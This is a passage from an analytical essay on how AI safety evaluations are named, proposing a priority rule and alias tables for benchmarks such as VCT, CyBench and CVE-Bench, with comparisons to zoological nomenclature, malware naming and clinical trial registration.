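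AI evaluators could review their existing names with far less work, since Evaluation Cards lists hundreds of benchmarks, not tens of thousands. But the 1980 reset worked because bacteriologists accepted the authority of one committee and one journal, and AI evaluators have no equivalent of either. They could still adopt its principle that a name should not block a later one if nobody can establish which test it referred to.

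### A priority rule for evaluations

The following rule for AI evaluations is an inference from the zoological and bacterial codes, and nobody has tried it.

1. A name dates from the day when the test has both a reference copy and a public, dated description with fixed wording that distinguishes it from similar tests.
2. The test's maker chooses its name. Someone else's heading counts only if the maker adopts it.
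3. The earliest name to qualify stands. If two tests share a name, the later test gets a new one.
4. If nobody can establish which name is earlier, the first published work to cite both and choose between them settles the matter.
5. A later name stays if nobody has used the older one for two years and at least ten organisations have used the later one, in at least 25 reports spread over a year or more.
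6. A maker may replace a misleading name, but must print the old name beside the new one and state whether the test has changed.

Many dangerous-capability tests have no paper of their own, so a system card has to count as publication if it has a date and fixed wording. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a PDF dated 4 May 2026, meets both requirements. A web page that the developer edits after release does not, unless each edition has its own date and remains available.

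OpenAI's entry for TroubleshootingBench describes the test adequately. Scientists with PhDs wrote up 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each, introducing an error and describing the failed result. The model has to give a short answer. OpenAI also explains how the test differs from ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which relies on well-known published procedures. A developer that wrote only "a harder version of VCT" would fail for the same reason as the zoologist with the 3.57%.

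The card doesn't link TroubleshootingBench to a reference copy. OpenAI could supply one by publishing a salted hash of the file. Until a maker does so, its test could have a provisional name. Bacteriologists already use such names, putting the word *Candidatus* before the name of an organism that researchers have described, usually from its DNA, but not grown in culture. These names have no priority. Even so, when researchers later cultured more than 30 such species, they kept the name in every case but one, according to Pallen. A provisional name would let people discuss a secret test immediately, without letting its maker stop others from using the name.

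Some headings in system cards shouldn't count as names. OpenAI calls one test "Cyber range" and another "Capture the Flag (Professional)". These phrases describe common types of exercise, and strict priority would give the first developer to print them exclusive use of ordinary words. Zoologists have the right to disclaim a name, and OpenAI could do the same by adding a sentence to its cards stating that the headings are descriptions and not names.

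That sentence would also stop "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" from competing with "Virology Capabilities Test". A maker often shares a test with developers before publishing it, so a developer's heading may be published first and would take priority on dates alone. Under their code of ethics, zoologists should not name an animal if they have reason to believe someone else is about to do so, and should wait at least a year before naming it themselves. For AI tests, reserving the choice of name for the maker is simpler.

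For a list of questions, the reference copy would be the folder with the tasks, reference answers and scoring rule, as its maker first published or hashed it. For Zero Energy, it would be the files that build the network. Since 2001, bacteriologists have had to deposit a new species' type culture in collections in two countries, and two custodians would be sensible for tests too. Deposited copies can still fail. According to LPSN, an American collection could not revive the type cultures of two *Anaeroplasma* species. A simulated network may stop running when the software it depends on disappears, so its custodian should run it from time to time.

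With reference copies, compilers can also record how certain they are that two names are synonyms. If developer B's "Water-Plant Intrusion" consists of the same files as Sluice, the two names are objective synonyms. SecureBio's and OpenAI's sets of virology questions differ in size, so calling their names synonyms would be a judgement that others could reverse.

**Preprint or release date.** Zoologists do not count preliminary online versions as publications, a rule that would suit AI evaluations badly. A conference paper may appear months after its preprint, and developers may already have used the test in system cards by then. Preprint servers also keep the first version with its date, so its wording is fixed. Biologists have not fully settled whether preprints should count. *What Constitutes a Publication under the PhyloCode* (2026) discusses whether this newer code, which names groups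 by their ancestry, should explicitly exclude preprints, even peer-reviewed ones.

Under the proposed rule, a preprint counts towards priority only once a reference copy of the test exists. If a group posts a preprint in March and releases its tasks in June, the name dates from June. Otherwise an organisation could reserve a good name by announcing a test it hadn't finished. A maker who must keep the tasks secret can publish a salted hash with the preprint and keep the preprint's date. A test described only in a system card takes the date of the first edition that meets the same conditions. If a document has no date, evaluators could follow zoologists and use the earliest day on which someone can show that it existed.

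### CVE-Bench under the rule

One CVE-Bench has tasks for exploiting flaws and the other has tasks for repairing them, so they are homonyms and only one can keep the name.

To prevent this conflict, the rule has to cover AI benchmarks of every kind. Both tests are benchmarks for AI agents, and the same databases and leaderboards may list them. A code that covered only dangerous-capability evaluations would ignore the test of repairing software, which is arguably not one. Zoologists similarly allow an animal and a plant to share a name, because their code covers only animals.

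It is less clear which test should keep the name. Zhu and colleagues seem to have posted a preprint of the exploitation test first, in March 2025. Wang, Liu and Xiao seem to have published their repair test in conference proceedings first, later that spring, with Zhu's paper following in the summer. The exploitation test keeps the name if preprints count, and otherwise the repair test does. The proposed rule accepts preprints but also requires a reference copy, so someone would have to check when each group released its tasks.

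The exception for established names doesn't resolve this conflict. OpenAI cites only Zhu and colleagues for the name, which is some evidence of how developers use it. But their test is the later one, so it could keep the name only if nobody had used it for the repair test for two years, and both tests date from 2025. In zoology a dispute like this could go to the Commission, but AI evaluation has no such body.

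If the release dates remained uncertain, the first published work to cite both tests and assign the name to one of them would settle the choice. This goes further than the zoologists' First Reviser rule, which covers names whose order nobody can determine objectively and lapses if evidence of the order turns up. This approach also gives the decision to whoever acts first, possibly a developer that already uses one of the tests. ICZN recommends that a First Reviser choose whatever best serves stability, so I would expect the exploitation test to keep the name, at least if readers mainly see the name in developers' safety reports.

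The other test's creators would then choose a new name. Three months would be a more realistic deadline than the zoologists' year, given how quickly developers release models. Until then, writers can add the authors' names to the test's name, much as zoologists put an author and year after an animal's name. No rule can correct reports written before the change, which will still contain plain "CVE-Bench".

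The rule is easier to apply to the two versions of HPCT's full name. SecureBio made the test and has since used "Pathogen", so the version with that word stands.

### Renaming and merging

OpenAI renamed and merged content-policy tests in its GPT-5.5 Instant card. These tests measure how often a model avoids producing forbidden material, not whether it has dangerous capabilities, but the naming problems are the same.

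OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" and said the evaluation itself had not changed. The old name was misleading because the test covers only graphic or gratuitously gory content, while a separate test, "violent illicit behavior", covers requests for help with violent acts. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.703 on gore, significantly below GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.867. Because OpenAI printed both names, a reader can connect this drop with the "violence" scores in earlier cards. Someone who searches only for "gore" will find a series that appears to begin in May 2026.

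In the same card, OpenAI merged "harassment" and "hate" into a single evaluation to remove overlaps, and called the result "hate". Suppose a model gave acceptable answers to 90% of 200 hate prompts and 75% of 100 harassment prompts, with no prompts in common. It would score 85% on the merged set. Anyone comparing this with the old "hate" score would see a five-point decline, even though the model had not changed.

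When zoologists merge species, they can safely keep the oldest existing name because merging doesn't alter any specimen. But merging two tests creates a new measurement, so the combined test needs a new name, such as "hate and harassment". When zoologists split a species, the type specimen ends up in one of the new species, which keeps the old name. But if the university group split its 40 Sluice tasks into two tests, neither would contain the whole reference copy, so both would need new names.

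OpenAI handled another change in the card more helpfully. When it began adjusting scores on HealthBench, its set of medical benchmarks, for the length of the model's answers, it printed the unadjusted scores alongside. On the version for clinicians, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 with the adjustment and 40.7 without it. A developer that merges two tests could likewise report the separate scores beside the combined one for one release, so that readers can connect the old and new series.

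A name can describe its object well and still cause errors. When geneticists typed the gene symbols MARCH1 and SEPT1 into Microsoft Excel, the program converted them to dates, 1-Mar and 1-Sep, and such errors reached published data. In 2020 the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves symbols for human genes, announced replacements, including MARCHF1 and SEPTIN1. The genes' numerical identifiers stayed the same, so databases could link the old and new symbols. Zoologists would have had to keep the original names, but geneticists risked the same error in every new spreadsheet, so renaming was worth the disruption.

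Makers of AI tests can start with names and version numbers that spreadsheets won't change. A spreadsheet would turn a benchmark name like "MAR-10" into a date. A version number such as 1.10 is more likely to cause trouble, because a spreadsheet will shorten it to 1.1, which is an earlier version. The three-part form that the International Network recommends, such as v1.10.0, stays intact.

### Should the earliest name win?

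Priority rewards speed. A group that rushed out a careless biology test under an obvious name like "BioBench" would keep the name, and a group that spent another year on a better test would have to choose a different one. AI companies also have a commercial interest in being first.

Priority can also preserve poor names. The ICZN does not allow even a name's own author to reject it as inappropriate, and Ceriaco (2023) notes that zoologists must use the oldest available name regardless of its "appropriateness". One result is *Basilosaurus* ("king lizard"), a fossil whale that its first describer took for a reptile. That name is unlikely to mislead zoologists, but an official who reads "violence" in a system card may well assume that the test covers help with violent acts.

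The best argument for priority is that people can agree on dates more easily than on merit. If a better name could always displace an earlier one, every maker could argue that its own was better, and readers would have to keep track of which name had won. Priority settles only what a test is called, so a carelessly made BioBench would gain no scientific standing from it. Requiring a description and a reference copy makes it harder to claim a name in haste, although a determined company could still produce both for a bad test.

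Poor names are a stronger objection to keeping the first name in AI than in zoology, so the proposed rule lets a maker replace a misleading one. However, a developer could also rename its test to distance it from an embarrassing result. Printing the old name beside the new one makes the renaming harder to hide, and a matching content identifier would prove that the test was unchanged.

The main alternative is to follow majority use. This would spare most readers from learning a new name and prevent an obscure earlier name from replacing a familiar one. But someone has to decide which uses count. A leaderboard that copies a label from a system card adds to the total even though nobody there may have chosen the name, which is presumably why zoologists exclude lists. Large developers would also have an advantage. OpenAI could print "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" in every system card and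 eventually outnumber SecureBio's own uses of "VCT". Majority use also gives little guidance when a test is new and easiest to rename, because it has hardly any users.

Without a central registry, priority is practical because anyone with two dated documents can apply it. Usage is better kept as an exception, to protect a later name when people have abandoned the earlier one. The thresholds proposed here, two years of disuse and 25 reports from ten organisations, are guesses, because most of these tests are too new to show how long a name takes to become established. If they are too low, a maker could lose its name after a short lull in use. If they are too high, readers will have to give up a familiar name because somebody found an older one in a neglected code repository.

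## Building and checking a table of aliases

Whichever name prevails, published reports will still contain the others. An alias table maps each name found in a report to one agreed identifier, so someone who finds a "Human Pathology Capabilities Test" in SecureBio's April 2026 report can learn that it is called the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test in later reports.

Evaluation Cards already keeps a table of aliases for AI benchmarks, so collecting, cleaning and matching names is existing practice. The idea of recording how closely each name matches, and on what evidence, is an inference, mostly from computer security, where companies have spent more than thirty years trying to match each other's names for viruses and hacker groups.

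### From a printed name to an identifier

Suppose a compiler wants every published score on Sluice. She works through the reports in six steps:

1. She copies each name exactly as printed, with the document and its date. From developer B's system card she copies "Water-Plant Intrusion".
2. She makes a second, cleaned copy that ignores capitals, spaces and hyphens.
3. She looks for the cleaned copy among the names already in the table. If it isn't there, she reads the description of the test and looks for a match herself.
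4. She records the kind of match, since a name may cover the whole test or only part of it.
5. She cites her evidence, such as a statement from the university group or a matching content identifier.
6. She keeps the original name in the row, whatever the outcome.

The last step matters because cleaning throws information away. In Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues file a result for "openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20" under openai/gpt-4o, but they also keep the date in a separate field and the original string beside it. Anyone who later suspects that two dated releases of GPT-4o differ in ability can still separate their scores.

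Each row should describe a name as used in a particular document. Two tests are called "CVE-Bench", so a single row for that name would be wrong about one of them.

For the fourth step, six labels cover the cases that have come up so far:

| Kind of match | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The name covers the same tasks and scoring rule as the identifier | "World Class Bio" and "World Class Biology", both used by SecureBio for one set of 96 questions |
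| Narrower | The name covers only part of the identified test | "WMDP Bio", used by xAI for the biology questions in WMDP |
| Broader | The name covers the identified test and more | "ABC-Bench", if the identifier is for its Screening Evasion task alone |
| Related | The tests share an origin or subject, but a score on one is not a score on any part of the other | The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio modelled on VCT |
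| Different | The names look alike and the tests have no connection | The two CVE-Benches |
| Unclear | The evidence doesn't settle the matter | Anthropic's "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion" and the Screening Evasion task in ABC-Bench |

Only "same" can be passed along a chain. If Sluice is the same test as Water-Plant Intrusion, and Water-Plant Intrusion is the same as some third name, then Sluice and the third name also match. "WMDP Bio" and "WMDP Chem" are both narrower than WMDP, but they don't match each other, because one consists of biology questions and the other of chemistry questions.

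Identical content identifiers prove that two names refer to the same test, and a statement from the test's maker nearly always does. A shared citation, question count and human baseline are together good evidence if nothing conflicts with them. Similar descriptions are weak evidence, as the example of BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA showed. A compiler who has only a similar description should enter "unclear" and leave the scores in separate columns.

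### How the Evaluation Cards matcher works

The software behind Evaluation Cards begins by putting each name in lower case and replacing every run of spaces and punctuation with one separator, so "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" all become the same key. It removes any version ending and stores it separately, which lets a database group the editions of a test without merging them. It also splits labels that combine a metric with a benchmark, such as "accuracy on GPQA".

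The matcher then tries four steps in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

1. **Exact match.** The original string is already in the alias table.
2. **Normalised match.** The cleaned string equals the cleaned form of a known name.
3. **Suffix stripping.** The strings match once the software removes an ending from a short list. For models, these endings mark different file formats or compressed copies of one model.
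4. **No match.** The string keeps its original form, stays in the database and goes on a list for a person to review.

For dangerous-capability tests, the cleaning would deal with the easy variants. "CyBench" and "Cybench" would match at the second step, as would "World Class Bio" and "World-Class Bio". "World Class Biology" and TakeoverBench's "Virology Capability Test" would match only if somebody had already added them to the table. "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" looks nothing like "VCT", so a person would have to find that connection by reading OpenAI's description.

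Reuel and colleagues keep the list of suffixes short because stripping too much would merge different models that share a stem. Safety reports contain many suffixes that must stay. xAI's card calls its model "Grok 4.20" in the text and "Grok 4.2 SA" or "Grok 4.2 MA" in the tables, where the letters stand for single-agent and multi-agent mode. A matcher that removed them would combine the results from the two modes. Removing "railfree" from a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol would be worse, because the word marks a model without trained refusals.

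The first step, exact matching, is the most likely to miss homonyms (different tests with the same name), even though the matcher treats it as the most reliable. As Reuel and colleagues describe it, the alias table maps strings to identifiers. If two papers use "CVE-Bench" for different tests, an exact match would assign both to whichever test was already in the table. Adding the source document to the lookup would prevent this.

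The matcher also has no label for a partial match, and one of the project's own worked examples shows why it needs one. Writer, a software company, reported that the model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.843434… on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest questions from the science benchmark GPQA. Evaluation Cards correctly identifies the test as GPQA Diamond but attaches a description of GPQA as a whole, which has 448 questions. The score can't come from a single run on 448 questions, because 0.843434 × 448 is about 377.9, which isn't a whole number. It is exactly 167 out of 198, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If the link between the result and the description had been labeled "narrower", readers would have known not to apply the question count.

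Compilers can use the same arithmetic to check other matches, but it works only for a single run with one point per question. It is better for ruling matches out than for confirming them.

The project handles summary scores more carefully. One HELM record lists GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks and the mean of those scores. Evaluation Cards marks the mean as a summary and leaves it out of overall leaderboards to keep readers from mistaking "Mean score" for another benchmark.

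### How often the matcher is right

To check the matcher, Reuel and colleagues drew 200 models, 200 benchmarks and 200 metrics at random from the *Every Eval Ever* collection and judged each result by hand. The matcher was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. None of these percentages is a whole number out of 200 (77.4% would be 154.8 benchmarks), so some cases were probably left out of the count. With a sample of about 200, the 95% interval for benchmark accuracy is roughly 72% to 83%.

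The matcher does best on models, probably because two public catalogues list them, one for models on Hugging Face and one for models that companies sell through an API. Benchmarks have no equivalent catalogue, so the matcher does worst on benchmark names, which matter most here.

A usable record needs all three parts to be right. If the errors were independent, the share of such records would be

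0.983 × 0.774 × 0.867 ≈ 0.66,

or about two-thirds. A comparison involves two records, and the chance that both are right throughout would be 0.66², or about 44%.

The errors are probably not independent. An obscure evaluator is likely to use unfamiliar names for the model, the benchmark and the metric, which would concentrate the errors in fewer records and leave more records entirely correct. At best, every record with a wrong model or metric would also have a wrong benchmark, and 77.4% of records would be entirely correct. At worst, no record would contain more than one error, and the share would be 100 − 1.7 − 22.6 − 13.3 = 62.4%. The estimate of 66% for a single record is therefore off by less than 12 percentage points, provided the three accuracy figures apply to records.

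For two records the assumption matters more. If both print "MMLU-Pro" and "accuracy", the matcher gives the same answer each time, right or wrong. The benchmark and the metric then count only once, and the chance that everything is right becomes

0.983² × 0.774 × 0.867 ≈ 0.65.

Even a wrong answer may do little harm in that case, because if the matcher files both scores under the same wrong benchmark, they still come from one test and a reader can compare them. The 44% figure applies to pairs of records that use different names, which is also where people most need an alias table.

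The published accuracy may also be higher than the matcher would achieve on new names. Reuel and colleagues refined their matching rules on the full dataset and then drew the sample from it, and they acknowledge that the results describe performance on familiar data. A better check would use names from system cards published after the rules were fixed. Two people could label these names before seeing the matcher's answers, and their disagreements would show which names are ambiguous even to careful readers.

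The matcher may be right for more than 77.4% of records. The sample consisted of entities, so a benchmark that appears in thousands of records presumably counted no more than one that appears once, and common names are more likely to be in the alias table already. But few dangerous-capability tests are that common, and many have a private question set and no public page from which to learn an alias.

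A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how often the matcher joins different tests and how often it fails to connect two names for the same test. A matcher that left every doubtful name for human review would make few errors of the first kind but many of the second. Whoever maintains an alias table for safety results should publish the two error rates separately.

### Why a false merge is worse than a missed match

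Reuel and colleagues write that, in their own statistics, merging different benchmarks makes evaluators seem to disagree more often than they do, and splitting one benchmark in two hides that several organisations have tested the same thing.

Something like the first error may already have happened with model names. Evaluation Cards lists two scores for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family whose largest model has about 90 times as many parameters as its smallest, so the two organisations may well have tested different models.

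A false merge can hide the fact that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Suppose a regulator regards a score of 50% on the original Sluice as a sign that a model needs stronger safeguards. A model that solves 22 of the 40 tasks scores 55%, which is above the threshold. Ten of those 22 are easy tasks that the university group later dropped, so on the shortened version the model solves 12 of 30 and scores 40%. If the alias table gives both versions one identifier and the developer publishes only the second score, the regulator will conclude that the model is well below the threshold. If the table lists the versions separately, the regulator will see that there is no published score for the original test and can ask for one.

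A missed match can also do harm, since the regulator may never find developer B's more alarming score of 75% under "Water-Plant Intrusion". But that score is still in the system card, and adding one row to the table would let her find it. A false merge gives her an answer that looks complete, so she has no reason to check it. I would accept many missed matches to avoid one false merge near a threshold.

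False merges can also spread, as has happened with the names of hacker groups. Security companies name these groups independently, and several public lists try to match the names. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) combined eight such lists, treating every listed alias as a link between two names and putting all names connected by a chain of links into one cluster. This sorted 3,287 names into 977 clusters. 62% of the clusters contained only one name, but the largest had more than 500.

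Much of that group of names depends on a single link, between "Operation Dark Seoul" and "Bronze Edison", which comes from one company's profile of a hacker group. With the link, all 514 names count as aliases of one another, which makes 131,841 pairs. Removing it splits the names into groups of 114 and 400 and eliminates 45,600 of those pairs. Roa and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the link is correct.

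Mapping names to fixed identifiers, instead of to each other, limits the damage from a wrong entry. If a compiler wrongly assigned one of the 114 names to the larger group, this would create 400 false pairs but leave the other 113 names where they were. Only merging two identifiers could join whole groups, so a merge should require a second person's approval and stronger evidence than an ordinary row does. For tables that already link names to each other, Roa and colleagues suggest looking for links whose removal would split a group, since those are most worth checking by hand.

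Two of their other cases support the labels "broader" and "different". The US government used "Grizzly Steppe" for an operation in which two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29, had both broken into a political party's systems. The lists recorded the operation's name as an alias of each group, which merged the two groups. "Operation Daybreak" is the name of two separate hacking campaigns. One online encyclopedia has a free-text note in both entries saying that they are not the same, but a list built from that data merged them anyway. A table should therefore give "different" a row of its own, where software can read it.

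### Shared names for viruses and hacker groups

Computer security has tried a common naming convention, a neutral numbering system and a translation table. The convention came first. In 1991 members of the Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO), a group of virus specialists, formed a committee to reduce confusion over virus names. Its scheme gave each virus a name with up to four main parts: family, group, major variant and minor variant. Related viruses would share the first parts and differ in the last.

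CARO could recommend names but had no power to make companies adopt them, as a member of the committee wrote in Virus Bulletin (1994). Bontchev, another member, lists the inability to enforce any scheme as one cause of the "malware naming mess", along with the large number of viruses and the lack of time to deal with them. Microsoft nevertheless still uses CARO's naming format for the malicious software it detects.

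Companies that share a naming format can still fill it in differently. In *CME RIP*, Seltzer (2008) gives the example of one virus that Panda called Bagle.BE and Sophos called W32/Bagle-AU. The companies agreed on the family but gave the variant different letters. G DATA's *Malware family naming hell is our own fault* (2021) reports that there was still no complete common list, and gives eleven other names for the malware EternalPetya.

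The numbering system was Common Malware Enumeration (CME). MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE list of software flaws, gave each major virus a number without changing the companies' names for it. According to MITRE's *About CME*, the aim was a "shared, neutral indexing capability". MITRE's *News & Events (2005 Archive)* shows that by December 2005 each entry also linked to the companies' pages about the virus, so the list worked as an alias table. eWeek reported that analysts at a conference in Dublin that year were already questioning the programme's value and its dependence on the large antivirus companies.

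CME stopped at 39 entries, the last of them in January 2007. MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME™)* attributes this to a shift in late 2006 from large epidemics to smaller, targeted attacks, which reduced the public's need for common names. Seltzer agrees that the need may never have been great, but he also blames the design. People were most confused in the first hours of an outbreak, when MITRE could not yet tell how serious it was or which companies' names referred to the same malware. By the time a number was useful, the crisis was usually over. A Kaspersky researcher added that his company was receiving tens of thousands of new samples a day, far more than MITRE could number. The press didn't adopt the numbers either, and called CME-24 the Kama Sutra worm.

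A compiler should be able to keep up with the number of AI benchmarks, because there are only hundreds of them and people use them for months or years. Timing is still a problem, because officials and journalists read a system card most closely in the days after its release, and most of them will miss an alias added two months later. A developer can avoid the delay by printing the test maker's identifier beside its own heading on the day of release.

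### The mapping of hacker groups since June 2025

On 2 June 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) and Microsoft announced that they would match their names for hacker groups without imposing a single standard. Microsoft could keep using "Midnight Blizzard" and CrowdStrike "COZY BEAR" for the same group. Reuters' *'Forest Blizzard' vs 'Fancy Bear'* (2025) reported that Google and Palo Alto Networks would contribute to a public glossary, and that Microsoft and CrowdStrike hoped to bring in the US government.

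Individual researchers had made such lists before by comparing what companies published. This time, according to CrowdStrike, analysts at the two companies worked through the overlaps together and had already matched more than 80 groups. That should produce better evidence, because the analysts know which attacks each name covers. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* objected that the result would still not be a shared public system independent of security vendors.

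Microsoft's published table has one column for its own names and another for "other names", but it doesn't show how closely they match. It lists CrowdStrike's LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA beside four Microsoft names, all for North Korean groups: Citrine Sleet, Diamond Sleet, Jade Sleet and Moonstone Sleet. The most likely explanation is that CrowdStrike's name is broader than each of Microsoft's. Reading "other names" as "same" would imply that Microsoft had four names for one group. Microsoft's search tool avoids this mistake by returning every row in which a name appears and leaving the user to decide which one applies.

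Microsoft has kept the mapping available and updated it. The editions dated 15 January 2026 and 6 March 2026 differ in size, at 27.6 and 24.9 kilobytes, but both are labelled version 1. Citing "version 1" does not identify which table a researcher used, so editions of an alias table need distinct version numbers as much as editions of a test do.

Google meanwhile introduced another set of names. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), dated 24 July, explains that two teams within the company had named groups separately and now needed one system. APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard and CrowdStrike calls FANCY BEAR, became LAKE RELIC. Google began with several dozen of the most active groups, and its platform keeps the old names and other companies' aliases searchable. Alias tables compiled before the announcement lack Google's new names.

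CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion?* recounts the 2025 agreement but reports no further results from it. The article lists the four companies as participants and does not mention the US government. The mapping has therefore lasted more than a year without reducing the number of names, though its founders never promised that it would. It has made translating between names easier for the groups it covers, but it needs continual upkeep. A shared register would need to settle who should do that work for AI tests.

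Google also warns that exact comparisons between companies' groups are "rarely possible", because no two companies see the same attacks. Roa and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to any common standard. A security company can't check a rival's attribution without the rival's private data, whereas astronomers can match entries in two star catalogues by position, even if the names differ.

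AI tests are relatively easy to match because two organisations can check whether they hold the same question file by comparing content identifiers or, for secret files, salted hashes. When someone compiling AI results has to enter "unclear", the missing fact usually exists and somebody could publish it.

### A sample alias table

The table below applies the procedure to names from six dangerous-capability tests. The identifiers follow the maker/test form and are only examples, because no maker has issued them. Here securebio/vct stands for the full set of 322 questions.

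| Name as printed | Printed by | Identifier | Match | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "VCT (text-only subset)" | SecureBio, April 2026 | securebio/vct | Narrower | The maker names the subset |
| "VCT" | xAI, April 2026 | securebio/vct | Unclear: same or narrower | Cites the paper that introduced VCT; question set not stated |
| "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" | OpenAI, August 2026 | securebio/vct | Unclear: broader or related | Credits SecureBio and gives the same expert average, but has 350 questions |
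| "Human Pathology Capabilities Test" | SecureBio, April 2026 | securebio/hpct | Same | The same report gives the name with "Pathogen" above the results |
| "WMDP Bio" | xAI, April 2026 | li/wmdp | Narrower | xAI states that it used the biology questions separately |
| "CyBench" | xAI, April 2026 | zhang/cybench | Unclear: probably same | Cites the paper that introduced Cybench; number of tasks not stated |
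| "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" | OpenAI, system cards | futurehouse/protocolqa | Related | OpenAI rewrote 108 questions as short-answer questions |
| "MakeMeSay" | xAI, April 2026 | openai/makemesay | Related | Same game, different opponent |

The entry for MakeMeSay does not treat xAI's test as an exact match for OpenAI's, although xAI uses OpenAI's name and credits OpenAI with the test. In MakeMeSay, one model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a codeword that the first model may not use itself. The score is the share of games the first model wins, so it depends heavily on how easily the opponent is fooled. xAI's opponent was a version of its own Grok 3 Mini, which did not exist when OpenAI described the test in 2024. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, and Grok 4 won 13%. Those results are comparable with each other, but a win rate against a different opponent belongs in another column. If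 xAI's version had its own identifier, such as xai/makemesay-grok-3-mini, its scores would match that identifier exactly.

For CyBench, the arithmetic check helps a little. Grok 4.20 scored 0.53, which is 21/40 rounded to two decimal places, so the score is consistent with the full set of 40 tasks. But 41 of the 101 possible two-decimal scores would be, and 0.53 is also consistent with several smaller sets. The match is probably right, and xAI could remove the doubt by stating the number of tasks.

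The two unclear rows for VCT matter more because developers and governments both rely on that test. xAI could settle the first by naming its question set. If OpenAI's set includes all of SecureBio's, the entry in the second row becomes "broader". OpenAI could then make its result directly comparable by also publishing its score on SecureBio's 322 questions alone.

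## What voluntary compliance achieves when nobody enforces the rules

Nobody can make xAI or OpenAI supply the details that would resolve the uncertain entries in the alias table. A naming code for AI evaluations will therefore work only if organisations gain from following it, or if someone they depend on refuses to deal with them until they comply.

### How a convention sustains itself

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how people can keep to a rule that nobody enforces. Each person prefers to follow it as long as the others do, and expects them to. Lewis built on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate with each other. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Other places would have worked as well, but the station stood out. The rule "use the name the test's maker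 gave it" stands out among possible naming rules in much the same way.

Suppose ten organisations publish test scores, and each decides whether to print agreed identifiers beside them. An organisation that does so spends 2.5 units of effort looking up identifiers and changing its report templates. It gains the equivalent of 1 unit for every other organisation that adopts the identifiers, because it can then compare its scores with theirs. With *k* other adopters, its net gain is *k* − 2.5 units.

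| Other adopters | Net gain from adopting |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 9 | +6.5 |

An organisation benefits from adopting only if at least three others have adopted, so there are two stable outcomes. If nobody has adopted, the first organisation to do so ends up 2.5 worse off, so nobody adopts. If all ten have adopted, each is 6.5 better off than it would be if it left, so they all stay. Any number of adopters in between is unstable. With three adopters, each would do better to drop out because only two others have adopted, while each outsider would do better to join because three have. With four, the adopters want to stay and the other six want to join.

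Four organisations that start together can therefore bring in the rest, although none of them would start alone. If free software filled in the identifiers and cut the cost to 0.5, two would be enough.

### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that only adopters benefit, but a developer that prints "Water-Plant Intrusion" above its score instead of an identifier can still read everyone else's identifiers. If it gets the whole benefit of 9 without adopting, adopting would reduce its gain to 6.5. Every other organisation faces the same choice, so nobody adopts, even though all ten would be better off if they all did.

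The truth probably lies in between. An adopter gets some benefits that others don't, such as scores that turn up in searches and fewer questions from regulators. If these make up half of the total benefit, adopting is worthwhile only once six others have adopted. If they make up a quarter, it is never worthwhile, because even with nine other adopters the private benefit would be only 2.25.

Some developers may also benefit when nobody can compare their results. Suppose one would lose 8 units if readers could compare its scores with its rivals'. It would end up 1.5 units worse off even if nine others adopted the convention, so it stays out. In the original example, where only adopters benefit, the convention can survive six such holdouts because each of the remaining four still has three other adopters. It would fail with a seventh. But a regulator may care most about the holdouts' scores,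 and a convention that survives without them doesn't help her much.

There is some evidence for this motive. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from general capability testing in which companies compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, or tried several variants of a model to do well on one benchmark. They warn that the same could happen in safety testing. A developer may also prefer not to reveal what it ran. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that companies may leave out details of elicitation because these could help attackers or have commercial value. The name of a test is rarely so sensitive, and a salted hash would protect the contents of a secret test, but the hash would not help a developer whose real worry is having its results compared.

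### Trial registration and the power of journals

Clinical trials posed a similar problem. A company that disliked a trial's result could leave it unpublished, and outsiders might never learn that the trial had taken place. US law required companies to register certain trials of treatments for serious conditions, and a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. But *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports that between May and July 2004, the drug industry had registered only 66% of the trials it was required to, compared with 95% for the National Institutes of Health.

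The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a small group of leading journals, announced that its members would not consider papers on unregistered clinical trials. New trials had to register before enrolling patients from 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted the records before and after the deadline. The total rose by 73% in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714, and the number of organisations registering trials rose from 667 to 1,969. Universities, foundations and similar bodies had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October.

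The count has no control group, and safety scandals over the drugs Vioxx and Paxil had already increased demand for openness. But two details suggest that the journals caused the rise. Weekly registrations spiked around the September deadline. And companies weren't just obeying the law, because 45% of the trials they added were of a type it did not cover, compared with 4% of those they had registered by May.

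Part of the spike was a backlog of older trials. A Japanese registry also peaked in September 2005, but *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that it then received fewer than 40 registrations a month for about two and a half years. The American registry sustained more of its increase. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported more than 200 new trials a week in April 2007, compared with an average of roughly 50 in the five years before the policy. The editors' rules covered only 12 member journals, but many other journals adopted them, which made it harder for researchers to avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere.

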